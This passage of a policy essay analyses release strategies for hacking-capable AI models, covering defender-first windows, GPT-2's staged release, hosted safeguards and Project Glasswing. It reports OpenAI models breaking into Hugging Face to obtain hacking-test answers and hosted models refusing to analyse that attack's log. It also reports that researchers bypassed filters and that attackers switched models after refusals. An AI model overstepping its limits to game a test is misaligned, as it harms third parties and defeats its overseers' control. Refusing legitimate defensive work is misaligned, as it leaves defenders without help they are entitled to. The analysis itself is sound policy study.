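With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, restriction prevents 26% of the harm by sophisticated adversaries if substitutes take 12 months to arrive on average, 15% if they take six months, 8% if they take three and 3% if they take one. The faster substitutes arrive, the less other benefit release needs to be the better choice. But if opportunistic misuse is so harmful that *g* is negative, release is worse however quickly substitutes arrive.

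These percentages probably understate how much harm a short delay can prevent, because they are calculated as if harm continued at a steady rate forever. If defenders are repairing their systems in the meantime, attacks do the most damage early on, so a delay of a few months prevents a larger share of the total.

When a hostile state already has a substitute, withholding the model doesn't limit that state. Safeguarded release is then better if the yearly gain in defence and other benefits, minus the extra opportunistic misuse, exceeds the yearly equivalent of the one-time loss from irreversible release. Thousands of extra users improve defence only if they find flaws that the selected defenders would have missed, or deploy repairs where those defenders don't reach.

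The time each side needs to put a downloaded model to use also matters. With Commey's example values, immediate safeguarded release beats a defender-first window only when defenders can put the model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries. Attackers who already have skilled staff and rented computers could well do this faster than a hospital.

### How much the ranking depends on the assumptions

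Commey chose his values to illustrate the trade-offs rather than estimating them from data. With his central values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which is only slightly better than releasing the model immediately with safeguards. He warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. In the central case, he also assumes that sophisticated adversaries need about 12.6 months on average to get a substitute, which is considerably longer than the measured lag in hacking ability. That lag is an imperfect guide to how long adversaries need, since they might steal a model earlier or take extra months to get an open one working.

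To test the ranking, Commey varied 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open release was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range he allowed for each input, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Hosted access was best in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. Safeguarded release narrowly stayed first with the wide ranges, at 33.4%.

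Within the ranges tested, the case for restriction depends more on how much harm casual users would do than on how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. Hosted access was best in 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter of adversary substitution rates and 12.9% in the fastest quarter. It was best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest quarter.

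Researchers have not measured either quantity. They also do not know how long ordinary defenders take to get a substitute, how much extra protection broad access produces, or how often safeguards block legitimate work. Commey's rates exclude common shocks, such as an open-weight release that gives every group a substitute on the same day.

### A game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

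Commey's formula takes the speed of deployment as given, but a better model could speed up both deployment and attack. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) represents this as a game. A laboratory first decides how many weeks to give a new model to a defender before releasing it to everyone. The defender and an attacker then compete over a few software flaws for 48 one-week rounds.

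The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it. Users install the repair gradually, and all of them have it after nine weeks, a figure based on the software industry's average repair time of 63 days. The attacker can either find the flaw and build a working exploit, or wait for the repair and work backwards from it. Once the exploit works, the attacker can use it every week, and the damage is proportional to the share of users still unprotected.

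Each attempt at a step succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model in use. If a step has a probability *k* of success each week, it takes 1/k weeks on average, and the average for a sequence of steps is the sum of these. Applied to a single flaw, the probabilities that Landolt and colleagues use imply the following averages, with one week for shipping the repair and without the attacker's option of working backwards from it:

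| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Weeks to a working exploit | Weeks to a shipped repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 10 |

Better models speed up both the attacker and the defender, but they help the attacker more and don't make users install repairs faster. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely improves, from −13.79 to −13.22, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that no user has repaired.

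Early access restores the defender's lead, as in the last row of the table. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the laboratory's best choice is to give the defender 24 weeks (168 days) of early access. Compared with immediate public release, this improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 and cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

The weakest part of this calculation is the source of its probabilities. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who read benchmark results and estimated each model's weekly chance of success. The panel's estimate for building an exploit rose more than sixfold, from 0.04 for GPT-4o to 0.26 for Mythos Preview, while its estimate for testing a repair only tripled, from 0.12 to 0.37. This difference is why the attacker overtakes the defender in the table. If AI has improved testing more than the panel estimated,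 equal access would be less harmful.

Landolt and colleagues checked whether uncertainty in these estimates would change the decision by drawing the probabilities at random from the panel's range of views. A period of early access was still best in 95% of draws for Mythos Preview and in at least 80% for each earlier model.

The length of 168 days is much less certain. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 84 days. The best window also depends on the laboratory's loss from delay, which Landolt and colleagues could not measure. They chose a value from the range where the best window was neither zero nor the maximum, and a larger loss would make the window shorter. The game also lets the defender see exactly how far the attacker has progressed, which no real defender can do.

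### Whether attackers wait for the release

In this game, the attacker uses the previous model generation until the laboratory releases the new one. The attacker cannot steal the new model or get an equivalent from a rival, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work. A window of 168 days therefore holds only if no substitute appears during that time.

AISI estimates the lag in hacking ability at about 120 to 210 days, and Barry estimates it at about 180 to 210 days. These measurements suggest that a laboratory can't expect a head start much longer than that.

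Mythos Preview provides a direct test of a 168-day window, which would have run from Anthropic's announcement of the model on 7 April 2026 to 22 September. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August, which was between 116 and 146 days after the announcement. Anthropic's own researchers treat GLM-5.3 as a substitute for Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start over malicious actors with similarly capable models, and that "those models have now arrived".

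If they are right, the assumption held for 69% to 87% of the window. For the last three to seven weeks, anyone able to run GLM-5.3 would have had Mythos Preview's exploit-building ability, even if Mythos Preview was withheld.

However, GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos Preview at everything. If Barry counted the lag of six to seven months from the August release, GLM-5.3 was level with the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true because a model can be an adequate substitute for some tasks and not others. For example, it may be good enough to build an exploit but not to carry out a long intrusion unaided.

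Some adversaries may have had a substitute much sooner. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites an AISI result, published on 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, in which another developer's closed model scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That developer could still refuse requests and ban users, so its model was a substitute only for people who could get around those controls.

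The assumption is wrong in the other direction for attackers who rely on open weights, because the gap at the start of the window was wider for them than it is in the game. In the game, they have the equivalent of Opus 4.6 from the first day, but in April 2026 no open-weight model was that good at hacking. GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, didn't come out until June.

Damage also may not follow as soon as a substitute arrives. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, agrees that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview, but over a month after its release he had seen little public evidence of change. He became less confident after a wave of serious flaws came to light in October. An attacker who has found a flaw still needs to reach victims, for example by getting them to visit a malicious website. Defenders who miss the deadline in Commey's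 formula may therefore have a little more time, though they can't know how much.

A laboratory's window of exclusive access ends, at the latest, when a substitute arrives. If an equivalent open-weight model came out after a month, a plan for 168 days of exclusive access would give defenders only about 30 days. Commey suggests tying a defender-first window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of judging it by its length. If a substitute arrives before defenders reach those milestones, continuing to withhold the model can still stop some opportunistic misuse, but it also keeps the model from defenders who were not selected for access.

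## GPT-2 and staged release

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nearly nine months because it feared that people would misuse the full version. About six months in, a group at Brown University published its own model of the same size. OpenAI therefore kept withholding the full version after losing its lead, but the staged release also produced an unusually full record of what a developer can learn between stages.

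### Four sizes in 264 days

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue with a page or more of coherent prose, though this usually took a few tries and the text sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and training code.

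OpenAI at first set no release schedule and promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, it switched to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the version published | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
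| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI released the full 1.5-billion-weight model 264 days after the announcement, based on the date in Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied the larger versions before their public release. The full model's text was only slightly more convincing than that of the 774-million-weight version, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing it.

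### What OpenAI did between stages

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's work during the nine-month staged release. Staff monitored websites and anonymous forums previously used to organise disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical understanding, and it had declined by mid-May. They found no sign that anyone was writing the code that misuse would require. They could not observe states or sophisticated criminal groups through this monitoring, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

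Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism tested whether GPT-2 could be misused by retraining it on four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist). They found that it quickly learned to produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after retraining.

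OpenAI built its own detectors, and the best one recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy. That isn't enough to police a website. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind, it will flag 950 machine-written posts and 4,950 human-written ones. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

The detection work also exposed a weakness in releasing the smaller versions first. Detectors trained on text from the larger versions worked well on text from the smaller ones, but those trained on the smaller versions did worse on the larger. A defender who prepared using only the version already published would have been less ready for the next. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by publishing samples of text from all four versions in May, six months before it released the largest model's weights.

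### Other people's copies

OpenAI acknowledged in February that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that doing so would mean renting 80 chips for a month, at a cost of about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight chips and a machine to hold them for about $20,000. Howard expected the delay to give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare.

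Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, was the first to publicly come close to replicating GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he described spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and using computing power that Google mostly lent him for free. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided against it.

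Leahy's model was much weaker than GPT-2. On perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, his *Addendum* (2019) gives 43.8 against GPT-2's 18.7 on one standard test and 109.5 against 8.6 on another. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had already released. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so the difference came from training details that OpenAI had not published. Keeping those details secret had delayed replication for a while, although Leahy believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them.

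The Brown University group succeeded in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2* (2019), reported that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had trained a model with 1.5 billion weights, with about $50,000 of computing power at cloud prices. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model built by other researchers to study fake news. Their model's perplexity was close to GPT-2's on most tests, and they put the weights online. They argued that many others could do the same, and that such models were the best tools for recognising machine-written text.

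These efforts influenced OpenAI's decisions well before November. In May it justified releasing the 355-million-weight version partly by saying that many groups could already train something similar. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. By November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI still finished its schedule, saying it wanted to give the research community a test case of a complete staged release. For at least its last two months, the delay therefore kept very little from anyone willing to look for a substitute.

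### Was the danger exaggerated?

Many academics reacted badly to the February announcement. According to Howard, they said that GPT-2 was only a larger version of an existing model and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract publicity.

Hugh Zhang argued more carefully for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Restricting access may be the only protection against destructive technologies, he argued, but deceptive ones lose much of their power once people know about them, as happened with Photoshop, so the best defence is to make them familiar. Zhang also thought that none of OpenAI's samples were good enough for a criminal to use directly. He later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong samples and that the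 real ones were closer in quality to those OpenAI had picked out.

He also argued that AI had advanced quickly because people could build on each other's published models and check each other's claims, and he feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy. He accepted that a short delay might sometimes be wise, but wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date.

Howard was undecided. He valued the warning, but pointed out that the most serious threat was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, and that a government could easily afford $100,000. Solaiman and colleagues nearly conceded this when they wrote that staging mainly affects attackers with low or moderate skill and resources.

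OpenAI's main defence was that AI researchers would eventually have to debate when to publish risky findings, as biologists and computer security researchers had long done. This argument did not depend on GPT-2 being very dangerous. In February, OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. Leahy came to a similar view, that the field needed accepted habits of caution before someone built something truly dangerous.

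The critics seem to have been closer to the truth about the immediate danger. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse in nine months, even though three versions of GPT-2 and the Brown model were public for part of that time. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than they had thought. In a retrospective quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Jack Clark, who worked on the release, compared the problem to trading in financial markets, because someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

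The attempt to set a norm of staged release had some success at first. Grover's developers released it in steps, and Hugging Face held back some of its own models. But the norm did not last among the leading developers of open-weight models. Commey notes that Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss could all be downloaded on the day they were announced. Before releasing gpt-oss, its own model, OpenAI tested what it could do after hostile retraining. This gave the company some of the evidence that a staged release is meant to provide, without waiting for outsiders to produce it.

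### What staging needs in order to work

A developer that releases a model in stages relies on any harm becoming visible before the next stage. GPT-2's stages were about three months apart. That is long enough to notice people sharing spam software on a forum, but Solaiman and colleagues expected such software to be slow to build. Three months without signs of harm were therefore weak evidence that the model was safe.

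A simple calculation shows how much the length of a step matters. If the first visible sign of a harm takes *d* days to appear on average, and is equally likely to appear on any day until it does, the chance of seeing it within a step of *S* days is 1 − e^(−S/d). The delays below are illustrative:

| Average time until a harm is visible | 90-day step | 30-day step | 11-day step |
|---|---|---|---|
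| 1 week | nearly 1 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 1 month | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 6 months | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

As the lag shrinks, a developer that wants to finish a staged release before others catch up has to shorten each stage, and the first harms it will miss are those that take longest to appear. These probably include disinformation campaigns and organised fraud.

Staged release also depends on monitoring between releases. OpenAI's staff read forums and outside experts ran studies, but its agreements with those experts took extensive negotiation. If releases were only a few weeks apart, a developer would need to have the contracts signed and the studies designed before the first one. Monitoring also becomes less informative when equivalent models are already in circulation. An investigator who finds a lot of machine-written spam may not be able to tell which model wrote it, so the discovery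 gives any one developer little guidance on whether to proceed.

Finally, staged release works only if nobody else publishes the next version first. If rivals had been a year behind, OpenAI could have completed all four steps before an equivalent appeared. The actual lag was about six months, which left time for three. With a three-month lag, a rival's full-sized model would have arrived around the time of the second step. AISI estimates that open-weight models now trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking ability, so a developer that repeated the 264-day schedule with a frontier model could expect an open-weight equivalent 54 to 144 days before the schedule ended.

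The developer also can't know in advance when another group will replicate its model. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they were largely unable to find out how other groups' replications were going, because laboratories keep unpublished work private. They recommended better communication between laboratories. This would help a developer end a delay that no longer served a purpose, but it couldn't make other laboratories wait.

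### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* (2026), Moonshot AI promised from the start to release the weights by that date, and said it was using the time to settle technical details with the businesses that would host the model and the volunteers who maintain the software for running it. The download page, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), displayed a countdown.

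In 2019 the public at first had only smaller versions of GPT-2 and had to guess how the full model would behave. Kimi K3's first users had hosted access to the full model, so whatever they found applied directly to the weights released later. But testing a hosted model can't show what people will do once they can retrain it and remove its refusals.

Eleven days is enough to find out whether the service works. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Eleven days is also enough to measure specific abilities if the tests are ready beforehand, which is how AISI and CAISI could fit in their joint hacking tests of Kimi K3. Outside researchers had to wait to learn how Moonshot had trained the model, because the technical report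 came out with the weights, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026).

Eleven days was too short to learn whether criminals would adopt the model, and a company with a vulnerable network had little chance of rebuilding it in that time. The fixed date also left less room to act on bad news. OpenAI had said in August 2019 that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plans for the full model. A fixed date of the kind Zhang wanted is fairer to researchers and easier to plan around, but a developer that intends to keep it whatever happens is only giving useful notice and no longer using the interval to decide whether to release the model.

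Even if Moonshot had spread its release over nine months, attackers could have used GLM-5.3, which came out in August, for most of that time.

Even after 27 July, access remained gradual because of hardware requirements, not safety. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, as Commey reports, so few organisations could use the weights on their own machines.

### Staging when there is no lag

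If an equivalent open-weight model already exists, releasing another slowly does almost nothing to keep its capabilities from attackers. The marginal risk, the harm the release adds to what is already possible, is small whether or not the developer waits.

Staging can still catch faults in the developer's own product. A rival's model may be just as capable without sharing the developer's faults, such as a tendency to give dangerous medical advice or a refusal that fails when the user changes language. Solaiman and colleagues looked for such faults in GPT-2 and found no significant difference in gender, race or religious bias between the two largest versions. However, the largest was more responsive to a language with a non-Latin script, so results from the smaller one did not carry over completely. A developer can correct such a fault on its own servers during a hosted trial. Once people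 have downloaded the weights, it can only publish a better version and hope they switch.

Publishing samples of a model's text before releasing its weights also retains some value, because teachers, publishers and websites can prepare to recognise that model's writing even if they can't recognise every other model's. In both cases, the developer can make each step as long as the work requires, because a rival's release doesn't make faults in the developer's own model less worth finding.

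## Hosted access and safeguards the developer controls

With hosted access, the developer keeps a model's weights private for as long as the model is in use, unlike GPT-2's staged release, which ended with the weights in public. Shevlane (2022) argued for this arrangement in *Structured access*, when researchers were mostly debating which models and code to publish. He treated an AI system as a tool that people could use without holding a copy. A developer could then offer a model's safe uses and withhold the dangerous ones, whereas publication gives people both.

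To control how its system is used, a developer has to limit what users can do with it and stop them from getting around the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are easier when the model runs on the developer's servers. Shevlane acknowledges that the controls fail if other people can easily reproduce the system, and discusses the criticism that such controls concentrate power in the developer's hands. Commey adds that customers may have to reveal their work to the provider and may lose access because of its prices or eligibility rules.

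### What each layer can stop

Developers now combine several layers of protection, because each one misses things.

Identity checks can show who holds an account, but not who is using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Some facts about users are also hard to check. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

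Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This is the only safeguard inside the weights, so it is the only one that remains when someone downloads a model. AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. Even on a hosted service, a model has only the conversation as evidence of a user's intent, and a list of attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or from someone investigating the attack.

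Filters, or classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check requests and responses and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Researchers at Amazon still found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its filters should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more ordinary coding and debugging.

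A developer can make such a repair only because all requests pass through its servers, and it still has to make the repair. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to unlock a broad range of harmful behaviour in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Monitoring for patterns across many requests can expose a campaign whose individual steps seem harmless, though often only after it has hurt its first victims. Account bans then limit how many times someone can try. Suppose 1% of harmful requests get past the filters, and each attempt is independent. Someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, but if the developer closes the account after ten, the chance is about 10%. A banned person may open another account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious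 uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that did this.

With tiered permissions, a developer gives trusted users a less restricted version of its model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners doing defensive security work. This spares those partners many mistaken refusals, but anyone who steals a trusted account also gets the less restricted version.

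Finally, a developer can withdraw a model completely. This takes effect at once and, unless someone has stolen the weights, leaves no copies in use. It also cuts off every legitimate user, as happened with Fable 5 until 1 July.

### When a refused user can go elsewhere

These layers protect only the developer's own service, so they prevent harm only while the people they stop have no equivalent elsewhere.

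The government's order about Fable 5 followed the Amazon finding, and Anthropic checked whether other models could do the same things. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the incident, but it was right to compare Fable 5 with other models. If these results are correct, the suspension did little to keep this particular help from attackers.

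Four days into the suspension, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. It scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 56 for Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. However, an overall score can hide large differences. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software engineering test.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to score how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. One criterion is how much the bypass adds to what people can already do with widely available tools, including weaker AI models. By this criterion, the same bypass becomes less serious as other models improve. This is a sensible way to measure marginal risk, but it could also give every developer a reason to relax its safeguards because another developer's are weak.

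SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, compared how readily leading models help with dangerous work. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in these subjects. Someone refused by Opus can therefore get help from GLM-5.2, a somewhat weaker model, without having to remove its safeguards.

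The comparison has limits. Because Opus kept refusing, SaferAI could not fully measure its hacking ability, so the gap between the two models may be larger than it appears. GLM-5.2's result also probably depends on the tasks, since CAISI found that it refused most openly malicious requests. The difference reflects the two companies' choices as well as whether the models are open or closed, since Z.ai could have trained its model to refuse more.

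Z.ai was more careful with the next version. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and gave access only to selected security partners. During those two weeks, Z.ai had the same control over the model as a closed developer would.

### Skilled attackers and casual misusers

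Refusal affects people differently depending on how far they will go to find another model. Let *b* be the share of harmful work that the safeguards block, *a* the chance that a blocked person turns to a substitute, and *q* the harm they can do with the substitute, as a fraction of what they could have done with the hosted model. The safeguards then prevent this share of the harm:

b × (1 − aq)

The illustrative table below assumes that safeguards block 90% of harmful work, and that 90% of blocked skilled attackers switch to an open-weight model but only 20% of blocked casual misusers do. The value of *q* is based on AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for the length of hacking tasks, and on the assumption that harm is proportional to that length.

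| Lag | Substitute's ability (*q*) | Harm prevented, skilled attackers | Harm prevented, casual misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.17 | 76% | 87% |
| 6 months | 0.41 | 57% | 83% |
| 4 months | 0.55 | 45% | 80% |
| None | 1.00 | 9% | 72% |

As the lag disappears, safeguards lose most of their effect on skilled attackers but keep most of their effect on casual misusers. The result for casual misusers depends almost entirely on the assumption that few of them switch. If 80% switched, the safeguards would prevent only 18% of casual misusers' harm at zero lag.

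There is direct evidence that some skilled attackers switch models when safeguards block them. CybersecAsia describes a hacker who used DeepSeek's model to target more than 460 systems and broke into at least three organisations. The hacker had also tried Claude Code and OpenAI's models, but their safeguards blocked the requests and the hacker lost the account. This case doesn't show whether Claude would have made the attacks more successful.

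Some attackers don't need to switch to an open model. Lawfare cites a report on a single hacker who used two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. Lawfare itself judges that open-weight models speed up experts' work but can't yet run a whole campaign for someone who simply asks. For now, an unskilled person who switches to an open model still lacks some of the skill an expert would bring.

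That gap in skill matters less than it used to. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found that the least skilled attackers it had banned averaged about 16 distinct techniques, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. A casual misuser who finds a model that doesn't refuse can therefore attempt much of what only experts could do before.

Commey, who assumes that even removable safeguards deter some casual misuse, gives a condition for whether a developer of an open-weight model should include them. Leaving aside other differences between the two kinds of release, they are worth including when

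δm > fd

Here *m* is the harm that casual misusers would do without the safeguards, and δ is the share of that harm the safeguards deter. *d* is the harm that defenders could prevent with an unrestricted model, and *f* is the share of that harm they would fail to prevent because of the safeguards. Commey's illustrative values are 0.62 for δ and 0.13 for *f*. With these values, safeguards are worthwhile if casual misuse would do more than about 21% as much harm as defenders could prevent.

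No one has measured δ, and 0.62 may be too high. The Centre for Future Generations points out that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards already removed, so a casual misuser doesn't need to know how to remove them. The default then deters only people who don't look for such a version or can't run one. It deters nobody from tasks that the original model never refused, as with GLM-5.2 in SaferAI's tests.

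### Hugging Face's investigation

Safeguards also block people the developer would want to help. After the break-in of July 2026, for example, the Hugging Face team had to turn to GLM-5.2. The attacking AI agent got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine used to process uploads. It collected passwords and other credentials, then spread to several internal computer clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

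*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the hosted models Claude Opus and Fable would not analyse the log of the agent's actions. The team instead used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

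When Hugging Face published its report of the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. The attack turned out to have come from OpenAI's own models, which were trying to get the answers to a hacking test. Controls on customer accounts could not have stopped them, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

This incident shows that safeguards can block urgent defensive work, and that an open-weight model some months behind the frontier can be good enough for that work. One case can't show how often this happens, and Hugging Face is an unusual victim because it employs many people who can set up a large model at short notice.

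Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A prepared local model works however far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, and gets better as they improve. But a small hospital may not have the machines or staff to run one, and if it rents the machines, its attack records still leave its premises.

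Developers could instead approve incident responders in advance for a less restricted version, much as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and let them use it in an emergency. Approval would have to come before the attack because responders can't wait for identity checks during one. Their accounts would also need protection from the attacker. The agent at Hugging Face collected credentials, and the criminals in Anthropic's report stole AI keys from their victims' suppliers. If a responder kept an emergency key on the affected network, the attacker might gain access to the less restricted model too.

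Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that fast. Papadatos has the better argument about hospitals, whose main difficulty is deploying defences. But a model could finish the investigation at Hugging Face by itself, and the open-weight model clearly helped with it.

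### What banned accounts still reveal

Many attackers continue to use hosted models even though they could download one, and developers learn a lot from watching them. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. About two-thirds had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The share of attackers Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

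Anthropic used the results to update its filters, aiming to better detect the most dangerous users. The increase in risk is less certain than it appears from the figures, because the study covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. The share could have risen because Anthropic changed how it found attackers, even if attackers as a whole had not changed.

Even state agencies haven't all moved to models they can run privately. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group, apparently Russian spies, that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. By using a hosted model, the group exposed its targets, its tools and one operator's alias to Anthropic, which shared intelligence with the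 authorities where appropriate. The group may have accepted this risk because Claude was better or more convenient than the alternatives, but the report does not establish why.

Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in that report involved Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic credits the models' stronger safeguards for the lack of malicious hacking. That may be right, but the evidence is limited because the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the public could use Fable 5 for only about two months of that time.

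Any one developer sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a tip from WhatsApp led the company to a scam network in Cambodia that was using ChatGPT for fake investments, fake romances and police impersonation. OpenAI then passed further evidence to other companies and the authorities. Such cooperation remains useful when the lag is zero, because a scammer with a private model still has to contact victims through someone's messaging service.

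Investigators know much less about attackers who run their own models. OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reports that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 could not always identify which model Chinese state-linked hackers had used. As the lag shrinks, attackers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave hosted services. If a developer bans fewer skilled attackers next year, it won't be able to tell from its own records whether there are fewer of them or they have moved to models it can't monitor.

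## Project Glasswing and early access for defenders

A developer that hosts a model can choose who uses it first. In April 2026, Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for public release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. The project is the clearest attempt so far to give defenders a head start. Participants found flaws much faster than people could check and repair them, and about four months later an open-weight model with comparable ability to build exploits came out.

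### Why Anthropic held the model back

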